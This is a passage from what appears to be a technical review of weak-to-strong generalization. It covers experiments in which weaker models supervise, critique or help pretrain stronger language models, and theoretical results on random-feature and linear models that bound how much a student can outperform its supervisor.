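| Student | Supervisor's score | Student before | Student after | Improvement | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.4 | 42.6 | 50.8 | 8.2 | 14% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 44.4 | 48.6 | 56.0 | 7.4 | 14% |
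| Qwen3-4B | 44.4 | 69.1 | 73.2 | 4.1 | 13% |

In points, the improvement shrank as the student's lead over its supervisor grew, but as a share of the errors the student had left to fix, it hardly changed. Raw gain over the supervisor shows the opposite trend, rising from 6 points for the first student to 29 for the last, but nearly all of the last student's lead existed before training. PGR can't be calculated because the table has no ceilings. Sorting the students by parameter count instead of score shows no trend, and the 7-billion-parameter student had the advantage of coming from the same family as its supervisor.

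Still, even a student 25 points ahead of its supervisor learned something from it, whereas ordinary on-policy distillation did harm across a much smaller gap. It lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to roughly 50%, close to the supervisor's 51.3%.

A second supervisor, also with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 67.4% on the same two competitions, 23 points more than the first. The 1.7-billion-parameter student did about equally well with either supervisor, and the 7-billion-parameter student did 3 points worse with the higher-scoring one. The first supervisor had improved by 18 points during reinforcement learning, and the second by 12. Like Yuan and colleagues' comparison of reasoners with non-reasoners, this suggests that a supervisor's improvement during reinforcement learning may be a better guide to its value than its score.

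*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on the same models, with 4-billion-parameter supervisors and 8-billion-parameter students. The scores are averaged over AIME 2024 and two kinds of logic and text puzzle, and over five points during training, so they reflect how fast the student learns as well as its final performance.

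| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained student | 13.2 |
| Supervisor | 44.0 |
| Direct-OPD | 37.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without a supervisor | 45.4 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 45.7 |
| W2SR, correct traces only | 48.6 |
| W2S-OPD | 49.2 |
| Park and colleagues' method | 60.8 |

Direct-OPD did worse than the supervisor here and 11 points worse than W2S-OPD. Since the two methods have much the same target, the difference probably comes from their settings. Park and colleagues took the settings from the original papers and note that both methods are sensitive to the strength of the transferred difference. The students started 31 points below their supervisors, so this comparison has little bearing on students that already outperform theirs.

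Park and colleagues' own method trains the student by reinforcement learning with known answers. The weak model's only role is to amplify the part of each update that lies along the weak model's own direction of change. One supervisor that solved 29% of a set of logic puzzles helped its student reach about 88%. Supervisors with more training generally made students learn faster. But the method judges success by the answer key rather than by the supervisor, so its results provide little evidence about cases where nobody has the answers.

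### Weak models as critics

A supervisor can also comment on the student's work without solving the problem itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the student writes an answer, the weak model criticises it, and the student revises. Without any training, this raised Qwen3-8B's score on 60 AIME problems from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems, with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic that scored 40.0% on its own. With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 went from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

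The critic may contribute little to the large improvement on IFEval. Given 16 attempts per prompt, Phi-4 succeeded at least once on 77.8% of prompts without critiques and on 90.8% with them. When the researchers reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, Phi-4 still succeeded on 88.0%. Most of the benefit could therefore come from getting a second try, but the study didn't test revision without a critique. On GPQA, however, the harmful critiques removed the whole benefit.

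Jin and colleagues then trained students to answer as they would have after a good critique. They kept only critiques that led to a correct revision, which again requires an answer key. Phi-4 rose to 68.7% on IFEval at its best point. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student rose from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 science questions but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Each task had only one pair of models and the paper reports no PGR, so these results can't show whether a larger gap helps or hurts a critic.

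Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Allspark*, report a small comparison for a related method, in which the supervisor and student take turns writing a single reasoning trace and the student gives the final answer. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor with a frozen copy of itself as the student, rewarding the supervisor when the copy answered correctly. They then paired the supervisor with other students without further training.

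| Student | Supervisor | Maths | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 81.3 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Trained to help a partner | 89.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 96.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 93.0 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained to solve problems alone | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained to help a partner | 96.1 | 82.8 |

In maths, a supervisor trained to solve problems alone harmed the larger student more than an untrained supervisor did. The supervisor trained to help avoided most of that harm. It raised the smaller student's maths score by 8.5 points but didn't improve the larger student's, which had only 3.1 points left to gain. In logical reasoning, where both students had plenty of room to improve, each gained 1.6 points, or two questions out of 128.

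## Pretraining: a grid of teacher and student sizes

In the reasoning experiments, researchers trained the student on a weaker model's output only after the student had finished pretraining. The student had already learned a great deal by then, and much of the benefit probably came from drawing out that knowledge. A student trained with a weaker model's help during pretraining has much less knowledge to draw out, so any benefit has to come mainly from another source.

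Lu and Liu tested whether there is any. They pretrained 24 models with 0.7, 1.7, 3.8 or 8 billion parameters on 10, 30, 50, 80, 100 or 300 billion tokens of educational web pages. These models are the teachers, a better word here than "supervisors" because some of them are stronger than the student. The student has 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens from the same source. At each position in the text it had two targets, the token that really comes next and the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The loss combines them:

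L = (1 − α) · L_text + α · L_teacher

L_text is the ordinary pretraining loss, which penalises the student for giving the real next token a low probability. L_teacher measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and α is the weight on L_teacher. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary pretraining, and with α = 1 the student learns only from the teacher.

In effect, the student trains on a blend of the two targets. Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.3 to the real next token and 0.5 to another token. With α = 0.2, the student's target is 0.86 for the real token and 0.10 for the other. With α = 0.8, the targets are 0.44 and 0.40, so the teacher's mistake has much more influence.

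The key difference from the labelling experiments is that the student also trains on real text. In those experiments, it trains on weak labels alone, and correct labels are used only to measure the strong ceiling. Here, the baseline is a student trained on real text alone, which would normally count as the ceiling. If adding a weaker teacher improves on that baseline, the PGR is above 1. The experiment therefore tests whether weak supervision adds anything to correct answers, rather than how well it can replace them.

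### Twenty-four teachers for one student

For each teacher, Lu and Liu tried six weights between 0.2 and 1. The table gives the average change in the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks, relative to the baseline, with the best weight in brackets:

| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% (0.2) | −0.4% (0.2) | −0.8% (0.5) | +0.9% (0.4) |
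| 30 billion | +1.3% (0.2) | +1.4% (0.2) | +2.6% (0.5) | +4.3% (0.6) |
| 50 billion | +0.7% (0.2) | +1.5% (0.2) | +3.4% (0.6) | +3.2% (0.8) |
| 80 billion | +0.9% (0.4) | +1.8% (0.2) | +3.6% (0.8) | +3.9% (1.0) |
| 100 billion | +0.7% (0.4) | +1.9% (0.5) | +3.3% (0.6) | +3.2% (1.0) |
| 300 billion | +1.5% (0.6) | +4.3% (0.8) | +3.5% (0.5) | +2.8% (0.8) |

The weakest teacher, which had 0.7 billion parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens, made the student slightly worse. A teacher of the same size trained on 30 billion tokens improved the student by 1.3% in relative terms, or about half a percentage point. It did so even though it was smaller than the student, had less training and scored only 37.8% against the baseline's 40.1%.

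Weaker teachers generally worked best at lower weights. The weakest did best at 0.2, the lowest weight tested. An even lower weight might have avoided the harm, since a teacher has no effect at a weight of zero.

Chance could account for some of these gains. Lu and Liu trained a model of each size on 50 billion tokens twice, once as a teacher and once as a baseline. The two 3.8-billion-parameter models scored 42.9% and 42.2%, a relative difference of 1.7%, although the other three pairs were within 0.2 points of each other. Each distilled student shared its random seed and data order with the baseline, which should remove some of this noise, but choosing the best of six weights raises every figure slightly. But five of the six smallest teachers raised the student's accuracy. The four with the most training also improved its perplexity, a steadier measure than benchmark accuracy, by 1.6 to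 4.4% on unfamiliar kinds of text.

The differences among the strongest teachers also depend on how Lu and Liu chose the weight. With 300 billion tokens of training, the teacher of the student's own size helped most (+4.3%), ahead of the 3.8-billion-parameter (+3.5%) and 8-billion-parameter (+2.8%) teachers. When they chose a single weight for all the evaluations instead of one for accuracy alone, the gains were 3.2%, 2.8% and 2.8%. The trend is clearer among teachers no larger than the student, where more capable teachers mostly gave better results. Since the student is fixed, a narrower gap helped in these cases.

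Training on more real text helped more than any teacher did. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 39.9% after 50 billion tokens and 41.9% after 80 billion, a relative gain of 5%. *Distillation Scaling Laws* likewise concludes that training a teacher just to pretrain one student is a poor use of compute. A weak teacher makes more sense when it already exists, as a developer's previous models do, or when real text is scarce.

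### Larger students under smaller teachers

In a second grid, Lu and Liu varied the sizes of both teacher and student and trained every model on 50 billion tokens. These are the six pairs in which the student is larger than its teacher. Positive numbers are improvements over the same student trained on text alone. "Familiar text" is held-out text from the training source, and "unfamiliar text" is the average of 11 other collections, including code, mathematics, news and legal cases.

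| Teacher | Student | Perplexity, familiar text | Perplexity, unfamiliar text | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | 1.7B | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 0.7B | 3.8B | −1.8% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 0.7B | 8B | −3.2% | +1.4% | −0.3% |
| 1.7B | 3.8B | −0.3% | +2.7% | +0.1% |
| 1.7B | 8B | −1.9% | +3.4% | +0.6% |
| 3.8B | 8B | −0.6% | +4.8% | +1.8% |

On familiar text, every smaller teacher made its student worse, and more so as the size gap grew. The 8-billion-parameter student got 0.6% worse under the teacher closest to it in size and 3.2% worse under the smallest. The same student improved on unfamiliar text under all three teachers. Its benchmark accuracy rose under two of them and fell slightly under the smallest. However, most of the accuracy changes in this table are too small to distinguish from noise.

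The trend across capability gaps therefore depends on the evaluation. With the smallest teacher, larger students did steadily worse on familiar text and benchmarks, but their gains on unfamiliar text showed no trend.

The grid also has some bearing on bootstrapping, which moves up one size at a time. When each model taught the next larger one, from 0.7 to 1.7 to 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, the improvement on unfamiliar text grew from 1.6% to 2.7% to 4.8%. On this measure, small steps worked better between stronger models than between weaker ones. But the largest models also had closer benchmark scores, so the last step was a smaller increase in capability.

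Lu and Liu repeated part of the experiment with a different architecture and only 10 billion tokens. A 0.4-billion-parameter teacher worsened a 0.5-billion-parameter student's fit to familiar text by 2.5%. That measure again suffered most, but this time the other two hardly changed, so the teacher brought almost no benefit to offset the loss.

### Why fit and generalization separate

Ordinary pretraining directly optimises the student's fit to familiar text. The student has 50 billion tokens of this text to learn from, and a weaker teacher's probabilities are a worse guide than the text itself. Any weight on the teacher therefore reduces the weight on better evidence. This can set a larger student back more, because it learns more from the real text.

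The 0.7-billion-parameter teacher with 50 billion tokens helped the 1.7-billion-parameter student most on code and mathematics, which are rare in the training data. The student's perplexity improved by 6.8% on one collection of code, 3.9% on another and 3.3% on mathematical exercises. These three collections account for about four-fifths of the average improvement over all 11. The student got very slightly worse on news articles and multilingual questions.

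The teacher was not better at code than the student. On the collection with the largest improvement, the teacher's perplexity was 30.6 and the baseline student's was 20.8, yet the student trained with the teacher reached 19.4. So the teacher must have contributed something other than a better overall model of code.

In *A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (2024), a 1.5-billion-parameter model helped pretrain a 2.8-billion-parameter one by supplying next-token probabilities and selecting informative examples, which cut training time and improved the larger model. The paper's theory describes using the small model's probabilities as a tradeoff between bias and variance. The actual next token is an unbiased but noisy guide to what usually follows, because it is only one of several that could have. A teacher's probabilities are smoother, but they contain the teacher's mistakes. With many examples,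 the noise averages out and only the mistakes matter, but with few examples, smoothing can help more than the mistakes hurt. This would explain why a weak teacher helped with code but did harm on educational web pages.

Lu and Liu looked for a mechanism in individual tokens, about 500,000 for each model. At each teacher's best weight, the student's perplexity improved by at most about 1% on the tokens that the baseline found easiest and by 4 to 12% on those about which it was most uncertain. They then checked whether the real next token was among the ten likeliest according to the teacher and according to the baseline:

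| Real token among the top ten for | Share of tokens | Change in the student's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | about 68% | about 0% |
| Only the teacher | 2–5% | 30–40% better |
| Only the baseline | 2–4% | 55–65% worse |
| Neither model | about 23% | about 10% better |

They conclude that the student picks up new information where the teacher is right and is misled where the teacher is wrong, so some weight should stay on the real text. This is plausible, but the size of the effects is hard to judge. The groups depend on where the baseline happened to succeed or fail, so a second student trained on text alone would probably also do better in the second row and worse in the third. Comparing the distilled students with such a student would show how much the teacher contributed.

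### Training on the teacher alone

With α = 1, the student learns nothing from the real next tokens, so the experiment is the pretraining version of a labelling experiment. These are the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter student under the six smallest teachers, with the student's perplexity calculated from the reported changes. Lower perplexity is better, and the same student reaches 12.2 when trained on real text.

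| Teacher's training tokens | Teacher's perplexity | Student's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 21.2 | 20.5 |
| 30 billion | 16.3 | 16.0 |
| 50 billion | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| 80 billion | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| 100 billion | 13.7 | 13.8 |
| 300 billion | 12.5 | 13.0 |

The student scored almost the same as its teacher. At best, it closed about 8% of the gap between the teacher's score and the score it reached when trained on real text, and with the three best teachers it scored worse than the teacher. It did a little better on benchmarks. With the weakest teacher, its accuracy was roughly 37%, compared with 35% for the teacher and 40% for the baseline.

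OpenAI's largest pretrained students often recovered more than half of the gap on language benchmarks. This student started from random weights and learned only from its teacher's probabilities. The contrast supports the view that weak labels mostly elicit knowledge the student already has.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* covers the same design over a wider range, with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. It fits a formula for the student's loss on real text (the logarithm of perplexity):

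student's loss = L_T + g · (A/N^a + B/D^b)^c

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens for which the teacher supplies probabilities. A, B, a, b and c are fitted constants. The factor g shrinks as the teacher gets weaker relative to the student. The teacher's size and training matter only through its loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as good as a larger one with the same loss. Lu and Liu found the same for familiar text, but on unfamiliar text, small teachers trained for a long time did better than expected from their loss.

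The formula can't describe weak-to-strong generalization. Its second term is always positive, so the student's predicted loss is always higher than the teacher's. With the fitted constants, g is already close to zero when the teacher's loss is 15% higher than the student could reach with real text, so the formula predicts that a much stronger student will only match its teacher. Some students in the experiments did beat their teachers, but the formula still fits the measured losses to within about 1%, so those gains were probably small.

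The gains also disappeared once the student had enough teacher-labelled data to learn to reproduce its teacher, much as students declined when they trained for too long on weak preference labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) derives that an intermediate quantity of weak labels is best for linear models, and cites the distillation result as evidence that language models behave similarly.

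A wide capability gap does not prevent this decline, because a more capable student is, if anything, better at imitating its teacher. A gain measured with one amount of weak data may therefore disappear with more data, whatever the gap.

Mixing in real text changes the outcome. Lu and Liu trained the 1.7-billion-parameter student on 300 billion tokens, giving a weight of 0.2 to a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on the same number of tokens. The student still improved by 2.4% on unfamiliar text and 0.3% on benchmarks, though its fit to familiar text worsened by 0.8%. Most of its training signal came from real text, so training did not push it to converge on the teacher.

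A developer could also use the teacher only at the start. In Lu and Liu's runs, a higher weight on the teacher always made the student's loss fall faster at first, even when the teacher was so weak that the student ended up worse. *Distillation Scaling Laws* suggests beginning with distillation and switching to real text later. *Late-to-Early Training* (2026) similarly uses a small pretrained model during the early steps, training the first layers of a larger model to match the representations in the small model's last layers. Early in pretraining, the small model is the more capable of the two because it is already trained, so the capability gap changes sign partway through training.

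### The student's size and its amount of pretraining

A student can be ahead of its supervisor because it has more parameters or because it has had more pretraining. Most experiments with finished models can't separate the two, but Lu and Liu's results allow a rough comparison for familiar text, always with a weight of 0.2 on a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher:

| Change to the student | Teacher's training tokens | Teacher's effect before | Teacher's effect after |
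|---|---|---|---|
| From 1.7 to 3.8 billion parameters | 50 billion | −0.3% | −1.8% |
| From 50 to 300 billion tokens | 300 billion | +0.9% | −0.8% |

Both changes improve the student by about the same amount. A 3.8-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens has a perplexity of 10.3, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens has a perplexity of 10.2. Both also reduce the teacher's usefulness by about the same amount, 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. For fit to familiar text, the teacher's usefulness seems to depend on how much better the student is, whether the improvement comes from size or data. These are single runs with two different teachers, so the match may be partly luck.

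Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, varied only the amount of pretraining in an ordinary labelling experiment. Their students were checkpoints, or copies of a model saved at successive points during pretraining, with 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. A 1-billion-parameter model from the same family supervised each student. The students learned to judge which of two responses was more helpful or less harmful. Each checkpoint was trained on 4,000 weakly labelled examples, with five random seeds.

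The earliest checkpoints did not beat their supervisor. As pretraining continued, accuracy rose past the supervisor's, then levelled off and fluctuated. The pattern was similar for both families and both kinds of judgment. Yao and colleagues describe it as a phase transition and conclude that a language model acquires its capacity for weak-to-strong generalization during pretraining.

The early failures are less surprising when compute is considered. Yao and colleagues give the first 15 Pythia checkpoints as an example of insufficient pretraining. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints very often at the start, so these 15 cover less than 3% of the model's pretraining. The two Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one needs about 14% of its pretraining to use as much compute as the finished 1-billion-parameter supervisor. At the first 15 checkpoints, the strong student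 had therefore received far less compute than its supervisor. After the student reaches the supervisor's total, its compute grows only about sevenfold by the end of pretraining, so we can infer little about wide gaps from the later plateau.

A student's accuracy can also rise without the student recovering more of the gap, because the ceiling may rise too. To approximate the ceiling, Yao and colleagues trained linear classifiers with correct labels on each checkpoint's activations. Over the first 50 checkpoints, the classifiers' accuracy accounted for 44 to 90% of the variation in the weakly trained students' accuracy. It predicted the students' accuracy better than the model's pretraining loss did in three of the four cases and about equally well in the fourth. The classifiers' accuracy also rose early and then levelled off. The students may therefore have recovered a similar share of the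 gap throughout, and stopped improving when further pretraining no longer made the right answers easier to extract, even with correct labels.

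## Solvable models: when a larger gap provably helps

In experiments, a student's ceiling usually rises with the gap between it and its supervisor, so the effect of the gap alone is hard to isolate. Theorists avoid this problem by studying models simple enough that formulas give the supervisor's and student's errors as the gap varies. They can also start with an untrained student, so none of its gain comes from earlier training. The theorems are exact, but only under assumptions that language models often violate.

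### Random-feature networks

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, studied networks with one layer of hidden units. The units' own weights are random and never change. Training adjusts only the output weights, which determine how the units' values add up:

f(x) = w₁ · σ(u₁ · x) + … + w_M · σ(u_M · x)

Here x is the input, u₁ to u_M are the fixed random weights, w₁ to w_M are the output weights, and σ is a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A network's strength is its width M, the number of units.

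The supervisor has a limited number of units and trains on unlimited correct data, so all its error comes from having too few units. The student is infinitely wide, starts with its output weights at zero and trains only on the supervisor's outputs. Errors are average squared differences from the truth, scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1.

For ReLU networks, the student's error shrinks at least as fast as the supervisor's error to the power 1.49, apart from logarithmic factors. This exponent assumes Gaussian universality, which means that the errors would be the same if suitable Gaussian random numbers replaced the network's features. Without this assumption, Medvedev and colleagues still prove that PGR approaches 1 as the supervisor gets wider. For linear networks, where σ leaves its input unchanged, they prove an exponent of 2 for one kind of input data.

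If L is the supervisor's error and b the exponent, and if the ceiling is zero error, then PGR is 1 − L^(b − 1), ignoring constants:

| Exponent | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Reduction in error | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.068 | 0.68 |
| 1.49 | 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0090 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

PGR rises as the supervisor improves and the gap narrows, although the reduction in error gets smaller. This matches the language, chess and image experiments, in which stronger supervisors gave higher PGR. But the student is infinitely wide in every row, so the theorem can't explain why PGR rose with student size on the language benchmarks and fell on chess.

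In simulations with ReLU networks, a student with 16,384 units learned from supervisors with 16 to 256 units. The student's error was about 1.18 · L^1.85, where L is the supervisor's error, so a supervisor error of 0.4 would give a student error of 0.22. This fit suggested that an exponent of 1.49 was too pessimistic. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) has since derived an exponent of 2 for ReLU networks, again under a universality assumption. That result applies when the patterns that make up the truth all have the same degree of complexity.

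### How the student leaves errors behind

The exponent of 2 comes from how the supervisor's error splits into two parts. A supervisor that fits the truth as well as its units allow always underestimates it. If its error is L, its output is 1 − L times the truth, plus a spurious part that is unrelated to the truth and has an average square of L(1 − L). The underestimate contributes L² to the error and the spurious part contributes L(1 − L), which add up to L. With L = 0.1, the supervisor reproduces 90% of the truth, so the underestimate contributes 0.01 and the spurious part contributes 0.09. A student that learned the true part and none of the spurious part would have an error of 0.01, the square of the supervisor's.

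The student can do this because it learns some patterns faster than others. After training for time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of each pattern in the supervisor's output, where λ is the learning speed for that pattern. Simple, smooth patterns have a high λ. Suppose the truth has λ = 1 and the spurious part has λ = 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of the supervisor's version of the truth and 5% of the spurious part. By t = 500, it has also learned 99% of the spurious part, and with unlimited training it becomes a copy of its supervisor. The model thus reproduces the decline that Burns and colleagues saw when students trained for too long on preference data.

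Early stopping works only if the student learns the truth more easily than the supervisor's mistakes. That is plausible for a language model on a task it partly learned in pretraining. The condition fails when the mistakes follow an easy rule, like OpenAI's artificial errors on the longest questions. Oliveira and Paquette also show that a truth with both simple and complex parts can require incompatible stopping times, so the improvement may fall short of quadratic.

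A supervisor may also fail to learn the complex part at all. Suppose this part accounts for 0.20 of the truth's average square, and the supervisor's total error is 0.25. By Oliveira and Paquette's formulas, the student's error can't go below about 0.203. If the student could reach zero error with correct labels, its PGR would be at most 0.19. A smaller student that couldn't learn the complex part even from correct labels would have a ceiling error of 0.20, so if it also reached 0.203, its PGR would be 0.94. The larger student would do no better, but its PGR would be much lower because it could learn more from correct labels. This resembles the chess results, where accuracy levelled off while the ceiling kept rising.

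Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, prove a similar result for linear regression. If the student can represent some part of the truth that the supervisor can't, it won't learn that part from weak labels, however many it gets. This result doesn't apply to the overlap account of Shin and colleagues, because easy and hard patterns occur together in their examples, whereas the patterns in these models are uncorrelated.

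### A limit on the student's lead

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that no student in their setting can do much better than the square of its supervisor's error. For any σ, any supervisor width and any stopping time,

student's error ≥ ¼ · (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¾ · L²

A supervisor with an error of 0.9 has learned very little, and its student's error is at least 0.65, so PGR is at most 0.28. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, PGR is at most 0.91.

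Bootstrapping doesn't remove the limit. The average square of the supervisor's output is at most 1 − L, where L is the supervisor's error, compared with 1 for the truth. If each student in the chain starts from zero and trains towards the previous model's output, the average square never increases. The last student's error is therefore at least (1 − √(1 − L))², which is never less than L²/4. When L is 0.9, the last student's error is at least 0.47, so a chain might do somewhat better than a single step but could not produce a good student from a nearly useless supervisor.

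The argument depends on measuring squared error. On a yes-or-no task, only the sign of the output matters, so a student whose outputs are all a tenth of the right size can still answer every question correctly. The limit therefore doesn't apply to the accuracy scores in most of the experiments.

### From guessing to success

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) describes a binary classification problem in which the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50% and its student's can approach 100%. Each input is a long list of Gaussian features, and the correct label is the sign of one of them. That feature belongs to a small group with higher variance than the rest, and the group stands out more in the student's version of the features than in the supervisor's. The supervisor trains on n correct labels and then labels a larger set for the student. Each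 model fits its labels exactly, using the smallest weights that can do so. The student has all of the supervisor's features, so it could imitate the supervisor perfectly.

As n grows, the student's error goes to zero if the number of weak labels is above a certain power of n. With fewer labels, the student guesses at random, as its supervisor does. The theorem covers only a limited range of label counts, and Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its supervisor once the labels far outnumber the student's features.

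The threshold number of weak labels falls as the student's features improve. In one case the theorem covers, a favoured feature has n^0.1 times the variance of an ordinary one for the supervisor. If the student's ratio is n^0.7, it needs more than n^1.3 weak labels, and if the ratio is n^0.9, it needs more than n^1.1. With n = 1,000, and treating these powers as exact, increasing the student's ratio from about 130 to 500 reduces the labels it needs from about 8,000 to 2,000. A wider gap therefore helps here by letting the student learn from fewer of the same supervisor's labels, although raising the ratio above n^0.9 doesn't lower the threshold further in this case.

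Real experiments show no such jump. In Wu and Sahai's simulations with n = 50, the student's accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels. They point out that the jump becomes sharp only as n grows without limit. It also requires the correct answer to depend on exactly one favoured feature, and on real tasks accuracy would move between intermediate levels instead. In Jeon and colleagues' medical exam test, the 70-billion-parameter student learned very little from its near-chance supervisor, which would fit a task whose answers don't stand out in the student's features.

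### When the student's error falls faster

A supervisor trained on a limited set of noisy labels can also go wrong by fitting the noise. The usual remedy is regularization, a penalty on large weights. Moniri and Hassani (*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2025) analyse a linear supervisor and a linear student with the same kind of penalty. The student can often outperform the supervisor by applying its own penalty if the supervisor's is too small, but never if the supervisor's is already optimal or too large. A student with a different kind of penalty, better suited to the task, can beat even an optimally tuned supervisor.

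Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, ask whether the student's error can also fall faster than the supervisor's as the supervisor gets more data. Both models are random-feature networks with a weight penalty. The supervisor trains on n noisy labels, and each model's error falls as n^(−γ), where a larger γ means faster improvement. The best possible exponent is the same for both, so a student can't beat the exponent of an optimally tuned supervisor.

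A student can improve a lot on a badly tuned supervisor. In one setting that the theorem covers, the best exponent is 2/3, but a supervisor with too small a penalty has an exponent of 0 because it keeps fitting the noise. A well-tuned student trained on its labels reaches 2/3. If the supervisor gets 1,000 times as many labels, its error stays about the same, while the student's falls by a factor of 100.

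Whether the student should be wider than its supervisor depends on why the supervisor makes mistakes:

- If noise causes most of the supervisor's error, the student has to be the more constrained of the two. With unlimited weak labels, that means it must be narrower than its supervisor.
- If the supervisor's error comes mainly from its limited features, only a wider student can improve the exponent, and only for some tasks and settings.

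Finetuned language models presumably make both kinds of error. The result for optimally tuned supervisors is also less discouraging than it sounds, because the theory assumes that the supervisor's width can be tuned as well as its penalty and that its features are of the same kind as the student's, whereas no choice of penalty would give GPT-2 the features of GPT-4.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* distinguishes two kinds of strength in a student, its capacity and how well its strongest directions capture the truth. When both models can represent the truth and the student stops training at the best moment, PGR approaches 1 as the supervisor gets more data. In the paper's bound, extra capacity in the student doesn't speed this up, and can slow it slightly. It helps if the truth lies in a few of the student's strongest directions, because the student can then learn it before much of the supervisor's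 noise. In the paper's tests of pretrained image models, those that did better on the task needed fewer directions to keep 90% of their performance, which is consistent with this result. Parameter counts measure capacity, so they may miss the part of the gap that matters most.

### An intermediate number of weak labels

A student with too few weak labels to copy its supervisor exactly can avoid some of the supervisor's errors, even without early stopping or a regularization penalty. Zeinalpour and Najafi analyse students that train until they fit their labels as closely as they can. If the inputs vary in p independent directions, a linear student with m < p labels keeps only an m-dimensional part of what the supervisor learned, and it tends to keep the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the true function depends mainly on those directions, the student discards more of the supervisor's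 error than of the true signal. The student loses too much of the signal if m is too small, and it copies the supervisor exactly if m is at least p.

A student can outperform its supervisor without being the stronger model. In one simulation, the supervisor trained on 200 noisy labels in 400 directions, and a student of exactly the same kind outperformed it when trained on more than about 17 weak labels.

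Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the two models random features and remove the noise, so the supervisor's errors come only from its limited width. In this setting the student must have more features than its supervisor to beat it, but extra features alone aren't enough. The table shows what their formulas give for 400 directions, 20 of which determine the true labels, and a supervisor with 16 features. The formulas are exact only in the limit of infinitely many directions, but simulations at this size, with 320 student features, agreed closely with the theory except where the numbers of labels and features were about equal.

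| Student's features | Weak labels with which the student beats its supervisor |
|---|---|
| 160 | 330 or more |
| 320 | 45 to 143, or 649 or more |
| 800 | 42 to 386 |

With 300 weak labels, only the widest student beats the supervisor, but with 700, the two narrower students beat it and the widest just copies it. The narrower students have fewer features than there are directions, so they can't copy the supervisor exactly however many labels they get, and extra labels only make their estimates more precise. The effect of a wider gap can therefore reverse when only the number of weak labels changes.

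The thresholds don't transfer to language models, which are rarely trained until they fit every label and whose inputs have no obvious number of directions. But the solvable model, like the distillation experiments, is a reason to distrust a comparison of gaps that uses only one amount of weakly labeled data.

### Disagreement as a guaranteed gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the average squared difference between their outputs. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and this disagreement is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. The proof treats the student as the closest point to the supervisor within the set of functions that the student can learn, and applies a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The set must contain the true function and be convex,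 meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Li and Cai's example of a student that did worse than its supervisor violates the first condition, because the student couldn't represent part of the truth. The guaranteed gain can be computed without correct labels, but we can learn little from it about the effect of the capability gap. A student flexible enough to copy its supervisor exactly has no disagreement with it, and so no guaranteed gain, however capable the student is.

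### Features that change during training

Nearly all of these models keep their features fixed. The usual justification is that finetuning often changes a large network so little that it behaves like a linear model. But as Moniri and Hassani point out, Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains when they updated the features than when they trained only a linear classifier on top of fixed features.

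Moniri and Hassani therefore also analyse networks whose hidden units are trained for one step. The function to be learned has an easy part specific to the task and a hard part common to many tasks. The supervisor can learn only the easy part. The student learns the easy part from the supervisor and retains the hard part from pretraining. This is the closest of the models to the language experiments, in which students often knew much of the task beforehand. It also explains most clearly why a larger gap can help, since more pretraining can teach the student more of what the supervisor lacks. But the student must already have learned the hard part, which may not be the case for the best moves in chess puzzles.

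## What the trends imply for superhuman students

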